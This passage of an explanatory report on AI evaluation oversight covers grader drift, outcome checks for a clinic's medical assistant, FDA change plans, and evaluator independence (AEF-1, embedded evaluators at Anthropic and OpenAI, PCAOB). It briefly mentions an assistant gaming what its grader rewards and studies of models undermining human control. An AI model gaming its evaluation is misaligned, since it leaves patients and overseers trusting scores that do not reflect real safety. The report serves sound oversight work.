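| 3 | 89% | 3 | 2.32 | 3.96 |
| 4 | 88% | 4 | 3.32 | 7.28 |

The chart signals drift in the fourth quarter. Real readings would be noisier, so the signal might come a little earlier or later. If the evaluator checked every month and agreement fell by a third of a point each time, the total would pass 6.8 in the eighth month. Monthly checks are worth it because an AI grader can mark 400 answers cheaply.

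All of this depends on keeping the original baseline. If the evaluator instead treats each quarter's reading as the new baseline, every quarter shows a fall of only one point, far too small to trigger the three-standard-error alarm. The running total grows by 0.32 a quarter and takes 22 quarters, or five and a half years, to pass 6.8. By then, agreement has fallen to 70%.

Only the panel should be able to reset the baseline after a grader update, and only after seeing how the old and new graders mark the same answers. Otherwise, the baseline might be reset after every update just to make the chart look tidy. If new medical guidance makes some of the agreed verdicts wrong, the evaluator should correct those verdicts and recalculate the earlier readings.

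### Checking scores against outcomes

The clinic needs to compare the score with patient outcomes to detect whether the assistant has merely learned what the grader rewards. An anchor set won't show this if the grader hasn't changed.

The clinic already calls 100 patients with urgent symptoms each month. Suppose it finds six missed emergencies in a typical quarter, meaning patients who needed emergency care but whom the assistant hadn't told to seek it. The supplier then updates the assistant, and the score on urgent messages rises from 93% to 97%. The share of missing warnings has apparently fallen from 7% to 3%, so missed emergencies should fall roughly in proportion, to

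6 × 3/7 ≈ 2.6 a quarter

If the clinic still finds six, the score may have improved without the system getting better. If the true average is 2.6, six or more would occur by chance in about one of every twenty quarters. One such quarter is a reason to read the answers, and a second would be hard to dismiss as chance.

The clinic should count needless hospital visits as well. Otherwise an assistant that sends everyone to hospital would look excellent on both the score and the number of missed emergencies.

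### When the overseer's purpose shifts

The panel approved the evaluation to decide whether the assistant was safe enough to answer messages about symptoms. Two years later, the clinic may have no nurses left to resume answering those messages. Panel members may then start to ask which pass mark would avoid disrupting the service, without deciding to change the evaluation's purpose.

The best evidence of drift is in the panel's own decisions, since no statistical test would detect it. Once a year, someone outside the panel should compare those decisions with the purpose the panel first approved. If the panel has postponed three reviews and granted every exception the supplier requested, it is probably no longer protecting patients. The panel may have good reasons to adopt a new purpose, such as keeping an affordable service open, but it should do so publicly.

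### Approving changes in advance

If every correction needed a full panel meeting, the clinic would keep bad criteria for too long. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar problem with AI medical devices, which manufacturers want to improve often. The FDA lets a manufacturer submit a "predetermined change control plan" with the device and get certain future changes approved in advance.

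The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the current guidance, recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and their likely effects. In the 2024 version, the FDA requires the methods to include acceptance criteria set beforehand. A manufacturer that follows the plan can make the changes without a new application. If the updated device misses those criteria, the manufacturer has deviated from the plan. Significant changes outside the plan will probably need a new application, and the FDA can seek the seizure of devices that deviate from their plans.

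*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, which helps diagnose a disease that scars the lungs. The new version had to meet the original targets for sensitivity (the share of people with the disease that it identifies) and specificity (the share of people without the disease that it clears). The developers also had to check that the new version was no worse than the old one for particular groups of patients.

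A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) doesn't cover new uses, unrestricted replacement of the model or a device that keeps learning on its own, according to *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that only 43 of 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 had a plan, so there is little experience to learn from.

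The most useful feature for the clinic is that the product can change while the test it must pass stays the same. A plan that let the supplier change both would be worthless. The clinic could divide the authority like this:

| Change | Who may make it | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected spelling in a criterion | Evaluator | Verdicts on the anchor set don't change beyond normal noise |
| New version of the grader | Evaluator, after telling the auditor | It meets limits the panel set in advance for both kinds of error |
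| New version of the assistant | Supplier | It passes the approved test before patients use it |
| Urgent, stricter wording after a patient is harmed | The clinic's senior doctor | The panel confirms or reverses it within 30 days |
| Wording that lets more answers pass, a lower pass mark or a dropped criterion | Panel only | New approval with published reasons |
| A new use, such as advising on children's symptoms | Panel only | New approval, starting with the purpose |

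These rules make it easier to tighten a criterion in an emergency than to relax one. That seems right, since a few weeks of needless hospital visits usually do less harm than a few weeks of missed heart attacks. The 30-day limit keeps one cautious doctor from changing the standard permanently.

For every change, the evaluator should log the old and new versions, the date, the reason, who proposed it and who approved it. The log should also show how the same saved answers scored before and after the change, and whether the proposer already knew the assistant's score. El Filali and Bedar recommend treating test sets, thresholds and grading rules as evidence that auditors can examine. Without a log, an auditor would have to reconstruct these from memory and old emails.

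Small permitted changes can add up. The evaluator should therefore compare each new version with both the version the panel first approved and the previous version. If the plan allowed each update to be one point worse than the last, five updates could add up to a five-point drop that no one approved.

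## Keeping evaluators and overseers independent and accountable

The clinic's auditor and panel can compare each new version of the assistant with the one first approved, but the comparison is useful only if they are willing to report bad news. The auditor may be hoping for another contract, and the panel's chair may have known the supplier's founder for years. Ties like these can affect the result even when both people are honest.

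### How evaluators become lenient without being told to

Suppose the auditor's clinicians regrade 300 urgent answers and find 266 clearly acceptable, 14 clearly bad and 20 borderline. If the auditor accepts 10 of the borderline answers, the score is 276/300, or 92%. Accepting 15 raises it to 93.7%, and accepting five lowers it to 90.3%. An auditor who depends on the supplier's fee can therefore move the score by more than three points without giving any verdict that is clearly wrong.

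The choice of evaluator can distort the result even if every evaluator is scrupulous. Suppose the true score is 91%, and five honest firms differ in strictness, so that their results would scatter around it with a standard deviation of 2 points. A supplier who knows from experience which firm is mildest will hire that one. The highest of five such results is on average about 1.16 standard deviations above the middle:

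91 + 1.16 × 2 ≈ 93.3%

Evaluators can depend on a company even if it doesn't pay them. An organisation that studies the newest models needs access to them, and it may worry that the company won't invite it back after a harsh report. Its staff may also want to work for the company one day. Friendship can influence evaluators too, and is harder to regulate. An evaluator will probably be more easily convinced that a bad run crashed because of a faulty server if the explanation comes from an old colleague than if it comes from a stranger.

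Shared funders can make evaluators indirectly dependent on the AI industry. The nonprofit Redwood Research, which investigated a breach involving OpenAI's agents, relies on a $36 million grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that the funder's next wave of money depends on two AI companies' stock-market listings. An investigator's budget could therefore grow if the industry it investigates does well.

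The best evidence that these arrangements matter comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013). For half of 473 plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit, and the plants they audited cut their pollution. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it can't show how much of the improvement came from the payment rule alone.

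### What AEF-1 asks of an evaluator

The AI Evaluator Forum is a network of organisations that test AI systems. In December 2025 it published AEF-1, a standard on the independence, access and transparency of third-party evaluations, with a checklist for evaluators to complete. Transluce, a nonprofit evaluator, says on its *Governance* page that it founded and chairs the Forum. Staff of another evaluator, METR, helped write the standard, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025). Evaluators therefore wrote much of the standard by which they are meant to be judged, as often happens in young professions.

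Four of its provisions bear most directly on independence.

| Clause | Rule or question | Conflict it would catch at the clinic | Conflict it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | The provider of the system must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator | The supplier owns the auditor | A rival supplier owns the auditor |
| 2.4 | The evaluator must clearly disclose relevant potential conflicts of interest | The auditor's director is married to the supplier's founder | A friendship that nobody thinks of as a conflict |
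| 2.4(3) | The evaluator must disclose ownership stakes, including a competitor's | A rival supplier owns a tenth of the auditor | None of this kind, but disclosure doesn't end the conflict |
| 2.4(5) | Do staff on the evaluation also work for the provider or a direct competitor? | A grader works for the supplier at weekends | A grader left the supplier last month or starts there next month |

Disclosing a conflict of interest is the weaker remedy, because a reader who learns that the auditor owns shares in the supplier has reason to be suspicious but doesn't know how much to lower the score.

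### Joe Bak-Coleman's criticisms

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) first attacked the Forum's membership rather than its standard. The essay maps how billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities, how those charities fund evaluators, and how staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. Bak-Coleman asks readers to imagine the same arrangement with oil companies and a group called "Cleaner Futures".

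The map shows that the links exist, but not that they make evaluators lenient. Funders who fear a catastrophe could just as well reward evaluators for finding danger. But Bak-Coleman is mainly concerned with whether the public can trust the arrangement, and applies METR's own test for conflicts, which is whether a reasonable outsider would have "materially less trust in the assessment" if METR published every detail. Many reasonable outsiders probably would have less trust if they knew the details of some of these links.

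People involved in the Forum replied by pointing Bak-Coleman to AEF-1. Bak-Coleman responded on 3 December with a second essay, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), which argues that the standard is full of loopholes.

The complaint about employment is right about the wording of clause 2.4(5), which covers only people who "simultaneously" work for the company. The scientific journal PNAS, by contrast, asks authors about the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman found in METR's own list of disclosures that an evaluator had been discussing a job with Anthropic while helping METR assess the company. METR had therefore revealed the conflict, although it had accurately answered "No" to the checklist question. The general duty in clause 2.4 covers a possible job offer, but a less careful evaluator could answer the specific question truthfully and disclose nothing more.

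The complaint about competitors is also right about clause 2.2, which restricts only the company under evaluation. Anthropic invested in the research company Goodfire in April 2025, and OpenAI chose Goodfire as an evaluator in November 2026. If Anthropic still has its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would allow the evaluation to go ahead. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that no public evidence shows that Anthropic controls Goodfire. The rules for American heart-disease guidelines are stricter. A panel member with ties to a competing drug's maker may join the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations.

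The other criticisms concern family ties, future access and donors' investments. The checklist's specific prompts would miss an evaluator who gave his shares in a company to his sister and then assessed that company. This is a fair criticism of the prompts, though the general clause should again apply. Future access is a different problem, because disclosure can't remove an evaluator's hope of being invited back. Solving it would require a rule that someone other than the company decides who returns.

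The Forum could quickly fix most of the drafting problems by asking about the past four years, current job talks, close relatives and donors' holdings. Strict bans would have a greater downside, because few people know how to test the most advanced models, and many of those who do learned by working for the companies that build them.

### The FrontierMath dispute

An evaluator that promises a funder secrecy may disclose the funder's role late, as happened with the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. The research group Epoch AI paid mathematicians to write hundreds of very hard problems for it. On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Epoch did not disclose until around that time that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and could see most of the problems and solutions.

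Many of the mathematicians hadn't known who the funder was. Epoch's contract had prevented it from naming the funder earlier, and its leaders later admitted that they should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors.

None of this proves that OpenAI cheated. The released version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025, below the announced score. But that version differed from the one in the announcement, and the set of problems and the computing time had also changed. Outsiders couldn't tell how much each change contributed to the gap, and because the funding had been secret, an ordinary discrepancy looked like a scandal.

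Epoch published the terms of ownership and access, and arranged a set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI wouldn't receive. For a later, harder tier, also commissioned by OpenAI, it kept 20 of about 50 problems from the company. This is a better safeguard than OpenAI's verbal promise not to train on the problems, because Epoch can compare a model's scores on problems OpenAI has seen with its scores on problems OpenAI hasn't seen. If the clinic's supplier had to pay for the anchor set, the evaluator could likewise publicly disclose who paid and give the supplier none of the cases.

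### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Embedded evaluators are outsiders with ongoing, staff-like access inside an AI company. They can see more than a visiting auditor, but they depend on the company for a desk, a computer and permission to publish.

Anthropic's terms for METR changed quickly in autumn 2026. In a summary published on 1 September, METR (2026) noted that Anthropic had been able to review and edit the text. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written under terms that let Anthropic veto publication or redact anything, although the company made no redactions. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a METR team. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), six METR staff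 received this access, and Anthropic can't veto their reports. The company can still require some redactions.

The first large test of the new terms was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing employees and studying internal data. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

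Anthropic redacted nothing from the earlier review, which it could have vetoed entirely, but redacted a great deal from the later one, after giving up its veto. This is probably because the earlier reviewers had read one internal report, while the later team had seen much more that Anthropic had reason to withhold. METR was allowed to disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on them, and to disagree publicly. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in question was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

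OpenAI announced its own programme in November. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the evaluators are Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed account of any one evaluator's terms.

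In September, before either announcement, the AI Evaluator Forum published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories. The table compares the letter's conditions with the terms for METR and Transluce.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | What the letter's signatories want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of evaluator | Anthropic chose METR | OpenAI chose Transluce and must approve each embedded person | Several organisations with different expertise |
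| Payment | None, but free use of Anthropic's models | None, but OpenAI covers computing and workspace | No reward that depends on the findings |
| Access | "Employee-like" | A handful of models and selected internal tests, for six weeks | The same as highly privileged employees |
| Redaction | Allowed, and METR can disclose it | Allowed, and Transluce can disclose it if it affected the conclusions | Only for critical interests, within a time limit |
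| Publication | No veto by Anthropic | No results about internal-only models | Public release of findings and evidence |

The last row contains OpenAI's most serious restriction. Transluce will examine at least one model that only OpenAI's staff can use, but it can't publish what it finds. It will give its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which meets the signatories' demand for direct communication with boards. But if the committee does nothing, the public won't know there was anything to act on.

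Letting the company approve individual staff is more defensible, since it has to keep spies out. The agreement lets OpenAI screen for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Letting a third party review rejections would be safer, because a company could otherwise cite confidentiality to exclude a persistent critic.

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-level" access. Transluce itself says its access isn't at that level. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers the programme worthwhile but short of the promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also describes it as much more restrictive than promised.

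A dispute about scope followed within weeks. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had announced that six people from Apollo would spend four months studying whether OpenAI's models try to undermine human control during training, testing and internal use. In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI had interpreted this as "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, outside researchers warned that Apollo might be unable to reach a definite finding.

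Outsiders can't easily judge who is right about the agreement. But Apollo had insisted on the right to describe the agreement's limits publicly, and used it while the pilot was still under way. Without that right, readers of the final report might have mistaken a narrow finding for a broad one.

Anthropic meets the letter's conditions on access better than OpenAI does, but its use of the consulting firm Accenture as one of its evaluators is harder to reconcile with the letter. Anthropic and Accenture announced a multi-year business partnership in December 2025, and the signatories want evaluators to have no other significant commercial business with the company they evaluate. METR, which takes no payment from Anthropic, comes much closer to meeting that condition.

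### Who counts as qualified?

Evaluators need to be competent as well as independent. The White House accord doesn't specify what qualifications they need, and Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, considers this a giant loophole. Accreditation is an authority's formal recognition that an evaluator is competent and impartial. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assessments and would benefit from closing the loophole, but the point is still sound.

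The EU's AI Office has held a workshop on this subject. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on the qualifications and independence that outside evaluators of the riskiest general-purpose models should have.

How strict the requirements for evaluators are matters because of an exception in the EU's code of practice. Companies that sign the code generally have to use qualified independent evaluators for such models, but they can go without if they search early and can't find any. Strict requirements could therefore leave a company with no outside evaluator, for example if only three organisations qualify and all are busy, but loose requirements would let in incompetent ones. A register of qualified evaluators with spare capacity would at least let the AI Office check whether a company had searched properly.

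### Paying evaluators from a common fund

The experiment in Gujarat suggests barring companies from choosing and paying their own evaluators, but California's SB 813 doesn't go that far.

Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that the leading AI companies pay into a common fund, starting with money from their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. No single company could then punish a critical evaluator by cancelling its contract. But if the companies controlled the fund, they could still punish evaluators together, and they might all prefer lenient ones. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a separate body that would accredit and fund evaluators.

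A separate body seems the better of the two, provided it also assigns the evaluators. At the clinic, every supplier of medical assistants could pay the health authority a fee for each thousand messages, and the authority could pick an auditor at random from a qualified list. At $10 per thousand, the fee would bring in $26,000 a year from this clinic alone, since the assistant answers about 2.6 million messages annually. The lottery would prevent the supplier from choosing the most lenient of five honest firms.

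### Holding an overseer to account

Independence protects an overseer from improper pressure, but it can also protect a lazy or biased one from criticism. In a 2007 article, the Dutch political scientist Mark Bovens defined someone as accountable to a forum, such as a court or a parliament, if they have to report and justify their conduct to it, the forum can question them, and it can pass a judgement that may have consequences for them. An overseer that only publishes an annual report, which nobody may question, meets only the first of these conditions.

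The clinic's panel already publishes its reasons and dissents. It should also publish each member's interests and a list of the requests it refused.

To allow debate, the supplier should get a right of reply. The panel could send it a draft decision, allow ten working days for corrections and print the reply next to the final text. The supplier shouldn't be able to edit the decision itself. Patients need a similar opportunity, for example at a public meeting where panel members have to answer questions.

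People who didn't take part in a decision should hear any appeal against it, perhaps at the health authority. If only the supplier could appeal, only failures would be overturned, because suppliers never appeal against passes. A panel that dislikes being overruled would then learn to pass more systems. Patients and nurses should therefore be able to appeal against a pass. While the supplier appeals against a failure, nurses should handle the urgent messages.

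Fixed terms limit the damage a poor member can do. A single four-year term would be better than a two-year term that can be renewed once, because a member who wants another term has a reason to please whoever grants it. With single terms the panel loses experienced people, but it can reduce this loss by replacing only a quarter of its members each year.

Members should be removable only for reasons set out in advance, such as concealing a conflict of interest or being persistently absent. SB 813's list of reasons for suspending a verifier is a reasonable model. The clinic's director shouldn't have the power to remove members, since the director may want the assistant to pass. Whoever controls a sanction that holds overseers accountable can also use it to threaten them.

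If panel members were personally liable whenever a patient died after a missed warning, sensible doctors would refuse to serve or would reject every assistant, including ones safer than the nurses. The panel's insurer should cover honest mistakes, but not members who hide a payment or sign an approval without reading it.

### How a certifier missed the PIP fraud

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants across Europe and beyond. European law required an approved outside body to examine its quality system, and PIP hired the German certifier TÜV Rheinland to do this. For years PIP filled most of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. Several hundred thousand women received PIP implants.

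TÜV Rheinland visited PIP's factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit. Staff hid the industrial silicone and related documents before the inspectors arrived. The inspectors checked the quality system against paperwork prepared for them, and the paperwork was in order. They didn't test implants or examine the company's business records, although PIP was buying too little approved gel for the number of implants it sold.

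The French medical regulator uncovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons reported unusual numbers of ruptures. A court later sentenced PIP's founder to four years in prison.

It was much harder to settle whether the certifier, TÜV Rheinland, had done anything wrong. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or inspect business records, though they had to act on evidence that a device might be defective. A Paris appeal court nevertheless found in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. The EU had by then changed the rules, and its 2017 regulation on medical devices requires certifiers to make an unannounced visit at least once every five years.

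The supplier could deceive the clinic in much the same way. It might run the announced test on an expensive model, answer patients with a cheap one, and give the auditor logs that contain only the test. The supplier's bills from the company that hosts the models would be harder to fake. If patients' messages should have cost about $10,000 a month and the bill is $1,500, the auditor should ask which model answered them. The auditor should also visit without notice and compare some live answers with saved ones.

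TÜV Rheinland was a separate company with no stake in the implants. Even if its inspectors had been completely independent of PIP, they wouldn't have exposed the silicone by making the same announced visits and checking the same paperwork.

### Who checks the checker?

If every evaluator needs an auditor, and every auditor needs someone to check them in turn, the chain of oversight never ends, and each added layer is less useful than the one before.

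Suppose the supplier completely hides 5% of serious problems, so that nobody who relies on its records can find them. Each checker independently misses 10% of the rest. With n checkers, the share of problems that everyone misses is

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10ⁿ

| Checkers | Serious problems missed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 14.5% |
| 2 | 6.0% |
| 3 | 5.1% |
| 4 | 5.0% |

The second checker is well worth having, but the fourth is nearly useless. After two, the clinic would gain more from evidence that the supplier doesn't control, such as calls to patients or an unannounced visit. The calculation also overstates the value of extra checkers, since people with the same training, friends and funders tend to miss the same things.

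Financial auditing has the best-developed second layer of oversight. After the frauds at Enron and WorldCom, the US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to oversee the firms that audit listed companies. Listed companies and securities brokers fund it through fees, so the audit firms aren't its customers. It inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Its inspectors choose particular audits, read the working papers and question the auditors. It can fine a firm or bar it from auditing listed companies.

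The PCAOB's staff reported that 46% of the audits inspected in 2023 had at least one serious deficiency, meaning that the firm hadn't collected enough evidence for its opinion. The rate fell to 39% in 2024, and from 26% to 20% for the four largest firms. Most of the accounts may still have been correct, because a deficiency concerns the auditor's evidence, not the company's figures. Inspectors also favour risky audits, so the rates don't represent all audits. They are still worrying for a profession with a century of practice, and they are known only because a separate body inspects the auditors' work.

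The bodies that oversee evaluators can fail too. Former employees of the PCAOB, which inspects audit firms, joined KPMG and obtained confidential lists of the audits that PCAOB inspectors planned to examine. KPMG used the lists to improve its files before the inspections, and in 2019 it agreed to pay a $50 million penalty. The former employees had moved to better jobs at a firm they used to inspect, and critics of AI evaluators worry about the same incentive.

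Raji, Xu, Honigsberg and Ho proposed a similar oversight board for AI auditors in *Outsider Oversight* (2022). The draft Great American AI Act would give a federal centre some of the same powers over private verifiers. An AI oversight board could reopen a sample of evaluations, repeat part of each one and publish how often the evaluator's evidence was inadequate. New York's Comptroller did something similar with the city's hiring audits.

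The main difficulty is that inspectors of AI evaluators would lack the kind of detailed standards that PCAOB inspectors apply to audits. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to undermine human control. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that research on losing control of AI is too immature for much of the current talk of "verifying" and "auditing". An inspector could check that an evaluator kept its records and disclosed its conflicts, but would struggle to determine whether it had enough evidence to call the system safe.

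A board would work sooner for the clinic's assistant than for the most advanced models, because doctors broadly agree on what counts as a missed emergency and a second team can regrade its answers.

### What stops the regress in practice

In practice, every chain of oversight ends somewhere. The PCAOB answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which appoints its members and approves its budget. The commission answers to Congress and the courts, and voters can replace Congress. Elections are a crude check, since few people vote on audit quality, and elected officials can also threaten the bodies they oversee. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the PCAOB and move its work into the commission, but the provision didn't survive in the Senate.

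Having several parties provide checks is more practical than adding more layers of overseers. At the clinic, the auditor checks the evaluator, and the panel reads the auditor's findings. A second auditor, chosen by lot, could redo a tenth of the first one's work each year. Patients can complain to the health authority or go to court without permission from any of these people. A rival supplier also has a strong motive to point out an undeserved pass, but it may exaggerate, so the panel should treat its complaint as a reason to look at the answers.

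Public evidence helps most because it lets people with no official role check a result. Cotra prefers it to relying on experts' opaque judgement. The surgeons who noticed the ruptured implants weren't part of the certification system. The clinic can publish the grader's error rates along with what it already publishes, and let university researchers examine answers with patients' names removed.

Keeping evaluators independent and accountable remains partly unsolved, especially for the most advanced models. Much of the evidence about these models could help competitors or attackers, so the public has to trust somebody who has seen it, as readers of METR's report on Anthropic do. Outcomes are a poor check on approvals where the risk is catastrophic, because years without a catastrophe can't show that an approval was sound. A common fund can pay evaluators, but they still need the company's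 permission for access unless they have a legal right to it. A government could grant that right and send its own cleared experts, but if its military uses the same models, it has its own reasons to want them to pass.
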